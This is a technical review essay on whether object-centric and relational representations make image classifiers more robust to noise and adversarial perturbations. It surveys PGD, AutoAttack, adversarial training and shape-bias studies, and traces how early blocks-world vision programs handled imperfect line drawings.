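# Object-centric and relational representations as a defence against noise and adversarial perturbations in neural networks

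## Noise, adversarial perturbations and representations of objects

A neural network that classifies images takes in a grid of pixels, each with a brightness value for red, green and blue, and combines those values through many layers into one score for each class. It outputs the class with the highest score. This procedure does not require the network to represent the image as a collection of objects. Some proposals add this requirement, so that the network first describes the scene as objects, parts and relations, and then classifies the image from that description. Advocates expect such a network to make fewer errors when the pixels change but the objects do not.

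Researchers separately measure how models handle several kinds of pixel change. A *corruption* is a change not designed to fool the model, such as sensor noise, blur or fog. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, such as new colours, textures or backgrounds. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change computed to make a particular model err.

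The usual test for corruptions is ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur, fog and other effects at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Performance worsens quickly as severity increases. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), one large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) scores 7.7 at the mildest level and 41.3 at the harshest, where higher is worse. Distribution shift can reduce accuracy about as much as a moderate corruption. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, a widely used network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One version correctly classified 75.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 59.6% of sketches of the same classes.

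### The attacker's problem

Write x for an image, y for its correct label and f for a network with weights θ. The loss L is the quantity that training makes small, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a poor score. An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for the change δ to the image that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

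The budget ε limits the size of the change, as measured by a chosen norm. Most work uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. These values run from 0 to 255 in an ordinary image file, so the usual ImageNet budget of ε = 4/255 lets the attacker change each one by up to four levels. The usual budget for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, is 8/255.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for δ. The attacker starts from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is the same calculation that training uses, with the image as the thing to adjust in place of the weights. Each pixel then moves a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Any change that now exceeds ε goes back to the limit (the "projection"), and the cycle repeats, typically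 20 or 100 times. In one line, with step size η:

δ ← clip_ε(δ + η · sign(∂L/∂δ))

PGD almost always succeeds against undefended networks. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked three standard vision transformers with a perturbation budget of only 2/255, and PGD succeeded on 99.8% to 100% of images. A single gradient step did almost as well. Their own attack, which does not use the correct label, pushed the network's internal outputs away from their values for the clean image and succeeded on 97.4% to 98.4% of images.

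### Why noise and attack differ

A simple linear score explains most of why changing each pixel by two brightness levels can defeat a network that tolerates visible noise. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and its score is the sum of each pixel value times a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means "cat", a negative score means "dog", and each pixel may change by at most ε = 0.01.

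The attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every pixel with a negative weight. Each pixel contributes only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 contributions have the same sign and add up to 1.0. In general, the worst-case total is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, here 100.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by the same 0.01, the contributions are as large as before but mostly cancel. For independent tosses the variances add, so the typical shift in the score is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared weights, here 1. The score moves by about 0.01, a hundred times less than under attack. An image with a score of 0.5 is fifty typical shifts from the boundary, so this noise will in practice never move it across, whereas an attacker can do so by changing each pixel by just over 0.005. For coin tosses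 to produce a typical shift of 1.0, each pixel would have to change by 1.0, the whole range from black to white.

The factor of a hundred is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with resolution. Because the factor is so large, a model's stability under random noise is very weak evidence about its worst-case behaviour. The calculation does not cover fog and blur, which change neighbouring pixels together and by far more than ε, and so do damage without an attacker. It also assumes a linear score, whose gradient is the same everywhere, so one step finds the optimum. Deep networks are not linear, and PGD has to keep recomputing the gradient because it changes as the image changes.

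### What a robustness score measures

*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack or corruption. It depends on the attack as much as on the model. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes a ResNet-101, a common convolutional network, that its developers had hardened against attack. The network correctly classifies 71.0% of clean ImageNet images, 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD, and 42.2% under AutoAttack with the same budget. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it.

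AutoAttack is the usual test of adversarial robustness because it leaves the evaluator little to tune. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the suite as a combination of two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, a third gradient method that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's outputs. The first three are *white-box* attacks, meaning that they use the model's weights and gradients.

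Some papers give an *attack success rate* instead, the share of clean accuracy that an attack removes: (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy. For the ResNet-101 this is 34.5% under PGD and 40.6% under AutoAttack. The ratio can flatter a weak model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, lists a provably robust CIFAR-10 network with 44.73% clean and 32.64% robust accuracy, for a success rate of 27%. A network from 2018 on the same list has 87.14% and 44.04%, for a success rate of 49%. The 2018 network is right more often in both conditions, and yet it looks worse by the ratio. (Work on corruptions has a similar measure with a similar weakness: *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) divides the drop between severity 1 and severity 5 by the score at severity 1.)

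A subtler problem is *gradient masking*, in which a model looks robust because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow and stays at its starting point, even if a perturbation within the budget would cause an error. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an *adaptive attack*, and one of the standard techniques is to replace an operation that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth approximation.

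k-Winners-Take-All, a defence on the leaderboard, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the gradient jagged. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but fell to 7.40% with extra restarts of two of the suite's attacks. MeanSparse, a more recent addition, flattens small variations inside an already hardened network. It at first appeared to raise the best CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack using a smooth stand-in for the new operation reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below the network without it. The adaptive attack also eliminated the apparent gain in two other cases. On another CIFAR-10 network to which the developers added MeanSparse, it reduced the score from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without MeanSparse. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of the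 data, it reduced the score from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% without MeanSparse.

A defence that uses objects and symbols may choose the word "cube" and pass only that word to its next stage, which leaves no useful gradient through that choice. PGD against the whole system may then find few adversarial examples even if the system is not robust. An adaptive attacker would instead target the scores from which the system chose the word.

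### Adversarial training, the standard to beat

*Adversarial training* puts the attacker inside the training loop. For each batch of images the trainer runs a short PGD attack against the current network, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Formally, the trainer picks weights θ that minimise, over the training set, the maximum in the attacker's problem:

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

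The inner maximisation makes adversarial training computationally demanding. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite estimates that it takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. They reduced this by running most of the training on small images with one-step attacks, then finishing briefly at full resolution with three-step attacks. This allowed them to train a billion-parameter network on more than a billion images, which produced the highest ImageNet figure in the table below.

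| Network | Test and budget (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, undefended | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| WideResNet, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | own evaluation, 2025 |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | own evaluation, 2024 |

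The leading WideResNet, a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, needed 300 million synthetic images to reach its score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks this 2024 model first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues report the slightly higher 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, where they ran AutoAttack on their own model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a review of the whole leaderboard, lists the top ImageNet entry at 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. That entry also uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy may not survive an adaptive attack. The same type of network scores 59.6% without MeanSparse.

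The 2018 network at 44.04% was already adversarially trained, and the field has added about thirty points since. But adversarial training has drawbacks that a structural defence might avoid. Bunzel compared 30 hardened ImageNet networks with undefended ones of the same architecture and found clean accuracy 8.5 points lower on average. Protection is also weaker outside the training conditions. One of the stronger earlier ImageNet networks has 57.7% robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm, but 22.2% when the limit applies to the sum of all changes instead of the largest. Robust accuracy also falls under larger perturbations. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network with PGD-based training has 46.95% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the smallest of four perturbation sizes and 11.48% at the largest.

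Large multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, often process images with CLIP or a similar model and inherit its vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. Wang, Xie and colleagues measured a version of CLIP that classifies 76.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly, and its accuracy fell to 0% under attack at ε = 4/255. Earlier teams had added brief adversarial training on ImageNet after CLIP's normal training, and the best of those models reached 42.5% under attack. One such model improved on ordinary ImageNet photographs but fell from 70.8% to 32.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Wang and colleagues instead used adversarial images throughout CLIP-style training, and their model classified 74.8% of clean images correctly and 60.0% under attack. Adversarial training can therefore remove most of the vulnerability in large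 vision models, but only on a scale few groups can afford.

Any structural defence has to be compared with results like these at the same perturbation budget and under an attack that accounts for the structure, and the comparison has to include its clean accuracy.

### One scene in four forms

An image of a red cube to the left of a blue ball, stored as 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values each, is a list of 49,152 numbers. No single number represents the cube, and shifting the cube slightly to the right changes many of them.

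A conventional network compresses the list into a single vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. If the vector records only which features are present (red, blue, cube, ball), it fits a red cube and a blue ball as well as it fits a blue cube and a red ball. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this problem with a red apple and a green pear, and use an older name for it, the "superposition catastrophe". A network can avoid this by reserving a unit for each combination, such as "red cube", but ten colours and ten shapes then need a hundred units instead of twenty, and each further attribute multiplies the count.

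An *object-centric representation* uses a separate vector, called a *slot*, for each object. One slot holds the values for red, cube and a position on the left; another holds blue, ball and a position on the right; a third may hold the background. Red belongs to the cube because both are in the same slot. All slots share one format, and their order carries no meaning. Greff and colleagues want object representations to be separate and self-contained, like symbols, while keeping the graded, many-valued contents of an ordinary neural vector. The slots encode only implicitly that the cube is left of the ball, so a later stage has to compare the two positions.

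*Symbols with a relation* make it explicit:

red(a), cube(a), blue(b), ball(b), left_of(a, b)

The last item is a *relational representation*, which describes how the objects relate to one another. A logic program can use it directly to infer, for instance, that b is to the right of a. It no longer includes the exact shade of red or the ball's diameter. A slight change to the image shifts the numbers in a slot slightly, but it either leaves a symbol unchanged or replaces it with a different one.

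In every form but the first, a neural network called the *recogniser* must turn pixels into objects, parts or attributes before any other step, and its input is still x + δ. If the perturbation pushes the recogniser's score for "cube" below its score for "ball", the program receives ball(a) and draws valid conclusions from a false premise.

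## The argument that objects and relations should make networks robust

The researchers who proposed building networks around objects and relations wanted networks that could apply what they had learned to unfamiliar situations, and they often used "robust" and "brittle" in that sense. They were mostly not thinking about attackers, but their writings contain four reasons to expect such a network to withstand altered pixels. All four are complicated by the fact that a neural network must read the image first.

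### What the proponents claimed

Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, call a network brittle when it performs well on one task and badly on a very similar one. They built a system that learns a simple game by trial and error. The player steers a plus sign around a board, gaining a point for each cross it touches and losing one for each circle. A small neural network turns each frame into a list of objects with types and positions, and a symbolic stage learns which moves raise the score near each type of object.

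When the objects were placed at random, about 70% of those the hybrid system collected were crosses. DQN, a purely neural system, stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The hybrid still scored about 70% on random layouts after training only on a fixed grid. On the fixed grid, DQN did better, with 100% against the hybrid's 70%. These experiments test transfer from one layout to another. Garnelo and colleagues do not claim that their system resists noise or attack, and they propose a probabilistic logic to handle uncertainty in real data.

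*Reconciling deep learning with symbolic artificial intelligence* (Garnelo and Shanahan, 2019) sets deep learning the goal of discovering objects and relations in raw data and representing them in a form useful for later processing. Its abstract makes no claim about noise or adversarial attacks either.

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, puts robustness at the centre but defines it broadly. He calls a system robust if it applies its knowledge systematically and reliably to a wide range of problems, and carries it from one context to another as an ordinary adult would. His examples of failure include a classifier that misses a school bus lying on its side in the snow, and an adversarial attack in which adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage makes a reading system drop a correct answer.

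His main demonstration, however, concerns generalisation. He describes a network that learns to copy binary numbers from even examples only. Given 1111, it returns 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. A program that copies each digit in turn works for every number, including ones it has never been given. This guarantee applies to the program's operation on whatever symbols it receives.

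Greff and colleagues also aim mainly at generalisation, by which they mean recombining familiar parts in new ways. They want object representations that are stable enough to reason from, but concede that perfect reliability is impossible because sensory information is noisy and incomplete. They suggest injecting noise to test for reliability.

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) come closest to a claim about attacks in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. They argue that a model should be more robust to changes in the data if it captures how the data were generated, and not only which variables are correlated. If a classifier approximates the causal mechanism that leads from image to label, they write, adversarial examples "should be harder to find". They add in a footnote that attacks may still exploit the quality of the approximation.

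The claim also assumes that the image causes the label, as when a person looks at a picture and names what it shows. If someone tells a writer to draw a 7, the label causes the image and the argument does not apply directly. For that case, Schölkopf and colleagues point to classifiers that model how each class generates its images. They also say that a causal model should "probably" use objects as building blocks, because one can in principle change each object in a scene separately. This is an expectation about causal models, and a network with slots may or may not be one.

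### Four reasons to expect robustness

One reason to expect greater robustness is that representing objects could change the evidence a network relies on. Greff and colleagues cite experiments in which convolutional networks relied more on texture than on shape, and in which scrambling an image while preserving its local detail impaired the networks less than it did people. Cartuyvels, Spinks and Moens (2021), in *Discrete and continuous representations and processing in deep learning*, describe a network that relied most on the fingers of the person holding a type of prize fish to identify it. They also note that adding noise to a photograph, or removing its source tag, can change a network's answer while people still recognise the picture. A network that first had to locate the fish and describe its shape would rely less on the fingers. It should also tolerate more noise, since moderate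 noise degrades fine texture before it degrades outlines.

Discrete symbols can also remove small errors by rounding. In a digital circuit, a voltage slightly above or below its nominal value still counts as a 1, so small disturbances disappear at each step instead of accumulating. Cartuyvels and colleagues see a "potential for fault tolerance" in discrete symbols, provided the message contains redundancy. English is redundant enough that people can read a sentence with some of its letters covered. Greff and colleagues describe a continuous counterpart called an attractor network, which repeatedly updates its internal state until the state stops changing. A slightly disturbed starting point usually leads to the same final state. They warn that such networks are hard to train and can settle into unintended states.

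Separation should limit the damage when something changes. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations' altitudes differ between the two countries, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both. A model that stores the altitudes separately from their effect on temperature has to revise only the altitudes when it is applied to the other country. Schölkopf and colleagues expect small changes in data usually to be local in this way, and they "speculate" that a structure of autonomous modules would be relatively robust to changes in single components. In the scene with the red cube and the blue ball, a sticker on the cube should change the cube's slot but not the ball's.

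Finally, knowledge of how things relate could reveal that an object has been misidentified. Marcus gives the example of ripples on a lake that look vaguely like a car. Someone who knows that cars do not float will conclude that they are seeing ripples. Greff and colleagues similarly propose that a network could use the dependencies between a single object's features to correct small amounts of noise in its slot.

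Keeping objects separate conflicts with using them to check one another. Schölkopf and colleagues remark that forks and knives tend to appear together, yet a good representation may still treat them as separate entities. If the system keeps them entirely apart, misreading the fork cannot affect how it reads the knife, but it also cannot use a correctly read fork to help identify a blurred knife. Any connection that allows this help also allows an error about the fork to spread to the knife.

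### What the later stage can repair

Write the whole system as

y = h(g(x))

where g is the recogniser, h is the later stage that reasons over objects and relations, and y is the answer. If the perturbed image gives the same description as the clean one, so that g(x + δ) = g(x), then the answer stays the same whatever h does. All four reasons are attempts to make this happen more often, or to limit the harm when it does not.

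Suppose instead that the perturbed image of the red cube produces the description "red ball", and that a photograph of an actual red ball produces the same description. The later stage, h, receives the same input for both images, so it must give the same output. If the task is to name the object's shape, h must be wrong about one of them. Better logic or a larger knowledge base would not help, because the difference between the images was lost before h received the description.

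The exception is a description that no ordinary scene would produce. Computers store the letter A as 1000001 and C as 1000011, so flipping one digit can turn an A into a valid C with no sign of an error. If every letter has an eighth digit, chosen so that the number of 1s is always even, a single flip makes the count odd. The computer can then detect the error, but not which digit to change back. To repair one error, the valid codes must differ from each other in at least three places, so that the correct one remains the closest.

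The same holds for objects. If any colour can go with any shape, "blue cube" is as valid as "red cube", so h cannot detect a misread colour. If all cubes are red, h can detect that "blue cube" contains an error. Such redundancy works best against isolated errors, but all the readings depend on the same pixels, so an attacker can use one perturbation to try to change both colour and shape into a combination that h treats as valid.

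Background knowledge has a similar weakness, which some invented numbers for Marcus's ripples can show. If one such patch of water in 10,000 contains a car, and the recogniser's evidence favours "car" by 100 to 1, the combined odds are still about 100 to 1 against a car, so h rightly rejects the reading. In a gangster film, where Marcus notes that someone might push a car into the water on purpose, the prior might be one in ten, and the same evidence would make a car about eleven times as likely as not. But the strength of the evidence is an output of g, so an attacker who can inflate it to a million to one can make h accept "car" even when the prior is one in 10,000.

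### Rounding under attack

Ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples even though they already output a symbol, the name of the highest-scoring class, which usually stays the same when the scores shift slightly. Assigning symbols earlier, to objects such as cubes and balls, helps only if typical images lie further from the boundary between "cube" and "ball" than from the boundaries of an ordinary classifier.

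In the earlier linear example with 10,000 pixels, rounding would remove the effect of random noise, but an attacker with the same budget would still flip the symbol. Rounding then makes the error slightly worse, because h receives the word "ball" with no indication that "cube" was a close second. Passing on probabilities would preserve that information unless the attacker pushed the score well past the boundary. An attractor network also has boundaries, which separate the starting points that lead to one resting state from those that lead to another.

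The recogniser in Garnelo and colleagues' game has such a boundary. It compares the pattern of network activity at each object with the patterns of known types, using the sum of squared differences, and accepts a match if the distance is below a threshold the designers chose by hand. If nothing matches, it creates a new type. If the threshold were 1.0 and a circle were at distance 0.4, noise that raised the distance to 0.9 would have no effect, but noise that raised it to 1.1 would cause the circle to be classified as a new type. The symbolic stage keeps separate records for each pair of types, so it would have no record of losing a point to this object and would not have learned to avoid it.

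Having many objects gives an attacker more places to look. Let rᵢ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes g misread symbol i. If any single misreading changes the answer, the smallest successful attack on the whole system has size

r = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

Each additional symbol that the answer depends on can lower this minimum but never raise it. Keeping nine of ten objects intact protects the answer only if it doesn't depend on the tenth. A question about the ball's colour does not involve the cube, so a system that uses only the relevant slot has fewer weak points than one that uses the whole scene.

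Separation also depends on the kind of change. Moving or repainting one object is a local change both in the world and in the image. Sensor noise affects only one causal mechanism, the camera, but it reaches every pixel in the image and so can disturb every slot at once. An adversarial perturbation can do the same. Schölkopf and colleagues express robustness as worst-case performance over a set of permitted changes. They note that adversarial training uses a set of attacks, while they are interested in natural changes. A system that does well on one of these sets can still do badly on the other.

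If g gives the same description for every perturbation within the budget, the system is robust for any h, and the logic needs no separate defence. A designer could therefore apply adversarial training to g alone. The question would then be whether "cube" and "ball" are easier to protect than the final classes, given the same compute and clean accuracy.

### How errors add up

Even without an attacker, a system that needs many correct readings is more likely to fail with each reading it adds. Suppose that g misreads each of ten objects with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and that every object matters. The whole description is then correct with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so it is wrong about 40% of the time. More generally, n independent readings with error rate p contain at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

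| Readings that must all be correct | Description wrong if p = 5% | Description wrong if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% |

The last row corresponds to ten objects with four attributes each, such as colour, shape, size and material. To get all ten objects right 90% of the time, the recogniser needs an error rate of about 1% per object. Relations add more opportunities for error, because ten objects form 45 pairs and misplacing one object can falsify its relations to the other nine.

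Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because fog that obscures one object probably obscures its neighbours. When errors occur together, fewer images contain any error. The share of wrong descriptions could range from 5%, if all ten objects fail on the same images, to 50%, if no two objects ever fail on the same image. The calculation also counts every wrong description as a failure, although many questions do not require a complete description. It still shows why a recogniser that looks accurate on individual objects may be a poor basis for conclusions about whole scenes.

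Marcus himself writes that one cannot build a robust system from parts "with so little guarantee of reliability". He was writing about the language model GPT-2 and its erratic knowledge of how to light a fire, but the principle applies equally to a recogniser. His best example of symbolic reasoning, CYC, avoids the problem. This decades-long project to encode common sense in logic can draw subtle inferences about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but only because its engineers translated the plot into logic by hand. CYC has no vision, so it has no g that could misread anything. Greff and colleagues recommend that a network track its uncertainty about each object so that errors do not accumulate unnoticed. This may help the later stage give less weight to a blurred object, but it offers less protection from an attack that makes the wrong reading look certain.

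### Predictive features that people do not notice

Those who expect objects to replace fragile features assume that networks use those features only because they lack better ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. On their account, images contain many faint patterns that predict the correct label but that people do not notice. Training a network for accuracy encourages it to use these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny perturbation.

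Their definition makes the distinction exact. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature f assign a number to each image. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted δ for each image:

average of [ min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

The features that interest Ilyas and colleagues pass the first test and fail the second.

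To show that such features exist, they perturbed each of a set of CIFAR-10 images until a trained network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog with an imperceptible perturbation might now be labelled "cat", so most of the new training set looked mislabelled to a human. A fresh network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned something about real cats from perturbed pictures of other things. In a second experiment, they built training images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on those images in the ordinary way was somewhat robust, even without adversarial training.

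Critics accepted part of this. In a discussion that the journal *Distill* published later in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. These examples looked like plain bugs. Ilyas and colleagues answered that their thesis required only that some adversarial examples come from predictive features. Also in that discussion, Gabriel Goh showed that robust features had leaked into the randomly relabelled images and accounted for part of what a network could learn from them.

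In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues later reported evidence against the theory. The fragile features were of little use to networks trained by self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, and networks trained on the supposedly robust features mostly failed under AutoAttack. Schölkopf and colleagues had left open whether the steep gradients that attackers exploit belong to the function a classifier is meant to learn or are a defect in its approximation of that function. The evidence suggests that both happen.

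An object-based recogniser would not automatically stop using fragile features. If it is trained on labels such as "cube" and "ball", using any faint pattern that predicts "cube" lowers the loss, just as it does for "cat". The recogniser's output would then appear to describe an object's shape but depend on something else, as in the fingers-and-fish problem, even though the label is now used as a symbol.

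The case is less clear for slots trained to reconstruct the image. Their loss favours features that account for many pixels, and a faint pattern accounts for very few. The 2023 result gives some reason to think that fragile features matter less under such training, but it does not rule out bugs. The stage that predicts a class from the slots also usually learns from labels.

### Did more shape bring more robustness?

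*ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) provided the best-known evidence for stable features. The researchers made images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Counting only answers that matched one or the other, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it only 22% of the time. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. Training ResNet-50 on these images raised its share of shape decisions to 81%. Training it on repainted and ordinary photographs together reduced its error score on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted images, from 76.7 to 69.3.

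Repainting makes texture uninformative, but it also exposes the network to many altered images, so the robustness may not have come from shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* by training networks on different combinations of natural photographs, edge maps and repainted images. Repainting proved essential for high robustness to corruptions, but they found no clear correlation between that robustness and a network's preference for shape. They concluded that the variety of styles produced the improvement and that the shape bias was a by-product.

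These experiments concern corruptions. For attacks, the more reliable link seems to be that training for robustness increases reliance on shape. Zhang and Zhu (2019) found in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* that adversarial training made networks rely more on shape and less on texture. But reliance on shape does not necessarily protect a network. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) reported in *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* that CLIP follows shape more often than standard ImageNet networks do, yet the undefended CLIP model described earlier lost all its accuracy under attack.

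Shape bias is a weaker property than an explicit description of objects, so these results do not refute the argument that representing objects improves robustness. They do show that any test of that argument must control for differences in training. Object-centric systems often use their own training images, augmentations and pretrained networks, and each of these can change robustness by itself. A gain is evidence that object representations help only if a network without slots, trained on the same images with the same augmentations, does not show it.

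## How symbolic systems failed on noisy input

Artificial intelligence programs from the 1960s to the 1980s ordinarily used descriptions in terms of objects and relations, which Garnelo and Shanahan want neural networks to discover for themselves. These programs had a reputation for failing on imperfect input. Some of the failures can be traced to a particular rule or threshold, and the clearest cases come from programs that interpreted pictures of toy blocks.

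### From photograph to line drawing

Blocks suited early computer vision because their edges appear as straight lines. *How to See a Simple World* (Mackworth, 1975) reviewed the main programs and worked out from their published descriptions where they would fail. The earliest, by Lawrence Roberts, reduced a photograph to a line drawing, then explained the drawing as a combination of stretched and rotated cubes, wedges and hexagonal prisms. To test a shape, the program paired at least four of its corners with corners in the drawing, calculated the best-fitting transformation, and rejected the shape if the remaining error was too large.

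A slightly misplaced corner therefore did little harm. But the program needed a complete drawing, and Mackworth doubts that Roberts's simple line-following method could usually supply one. The result could also depend too heavily on the error threshold. In one picture of a compound object, the program's only evidence against a cube that did not belong there was that perspective made two lines converge slightly.

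Adolfo Guzmán's program SEE (1968) grouped regions into bodies according to how lines met, without using stored shapes. For example, a drawing of a cube with three visible faces has nine lines. Six form the outline, and three run from a central vertex to alternate corners of the outline. The central vertex is a "fork". Each corner that an inner line reaches is an "arrow", with the inner line as its shaft and two outline lines as its barbs. The other three corners are L-junctions.

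SEE counted links between regions as evidence that they belonged to the same body. A fork linked every pair of the regions around it, and an arrow linked the two regions beside its shaft. Each pair of faces on the cube received two links, enough for SEE to group them. If one inner line is missing, two faces merge into one region and the centre becomes an L, which contributes no links. SEE also cancelled an arrow's link if the far end of its shaft was part of an L. Under the rules as Mackworth summarises them, the two remaining regions would have no links between them, and the program would report two bodies.

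### Labelling a cube

In 1971 David Huffman and Max Clowes independently proposed a way to work out what each line in a drawing represents. A line can be a convex edge (+), where two visible faces meet like the outside corner of a box, or a concave edge (−), where they meet like the inside corner of a room. It can also be an occluding edge, where one surface hides whatever is behind it. An arrowhead marks an occluding edge and points along the line so that the nearer surface is on its right. The arrowhead can point in either direction, so a line has four possible labels.

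Very few combinations can occur where three flat faces meet at a corner. An L-junction has 4² = 16 conceivable labellings, of which 6 are legal. A fork has 4³ = 64, of which 5 are legal. Two facts about the legal lists are enough for the cube:

- Every legal L-junction contains at least one occluding edge.
- The shaft of a legal arrow is always convex or concave.

The method looks for labels that make every junction legal, with each line keeping the same label at both ends. For a cube in mid-air, the six outline edges are occluding and the three inner edges are convex. All seven junctions are then legal, because the fork has three convex edges, each arrow has a convex shaft between two occluding barbs, and each L has two occluding edges.

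Erasing one of the inner lines turns the central junction into an L, so at least one of its two lines must be occluding. But each of those lines is also the shaft of an arrow at its other end, so each must be convex or concave. No labelling satisfies both conditions, so the method returns no interpretation of any line, even though the eight remaining lines are all in the right place.

Mackworth counts this rejection as an advantage over SEE, which grouped regions without detecting that a drawing made no sense. If a drawing of a real object has no labelling, a line must be missing. Like a parity bit, however, the method can detect an error without locating it. In Mackworth's example, an L-shaped beam is drawn with one line missing. Adding a line in either of two places makes the drawing legal, and choosing the right one requires knowing the beam's shape. The method also misses some errors,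 since it finds a labelling for the Penrose triangle, an impossible figure.

### More labels or known shapes

*Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows* (Waltz, 1972) extended the method to shadows, cracks and some accidental alignments, which increased the number of line labels from 4 to 53. Waltz's program listed every legal labelling of each junction, then deleted any that had no compatible partner at a neighbouring junction. Each deletion could make others necessary, so the program repeated the check until nothing changed. To his surprise, this often left a single label for each line.

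Waltz handled the most common missing lines by adding junctions to the legal list. One was the L that remains when an all-convex fork loses a branch. With this addition, the damaged cube can be labelled. The two remaining lines at the centre can both be labelled +, the corner that lost its inner line becomes an ordinary L with two occluding edges, and the other labels stay the same. But Waltz allowed for missing lines only inside the scene's outline. He judged that a list covering every possible missing edge would be unmanageably long.

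Each addition also weakened the check. Waltz warned that the program could interpret a faulty drawing as if the data were perfect, with no sign that it should look for another reading. The result also depended on the order in which the program processed the junctions. In an early version, if a junction fitted no legal label, the program set it aside and continued. This left the rest of the scene correct if the faulty junction came last, but if it came early, its wrong labels spread and the program set aside sound junctions instead.

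The program in Falk's *Computer Interpretation of Imperfect Line Data as a Three-Dimensional Scene* (1970; journal version 1972) interpreted drawings made from television images of blocks on a table, using the exact dimensions of nine possible blocks. It divided the drawing into bodies, filled in some gaps, and matched each body to a block. Then it calculated what the whole scene should look like and compared this prediction with the original drawing.

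In one scene, the program identified both blocks and accepted its own prediction even though three lines were missing. In another, it mistook a partly hidden block for a longer one. The predicted block stuck out behind a wedge, which did not match the drawing, so the program tried the shorter block, and that fitted. Mackworth describes the 1972 version as allowing up to three predicted lines per body to be missing from the drawing, but trying again if the drawing contained even one line that the prediction did not account for.

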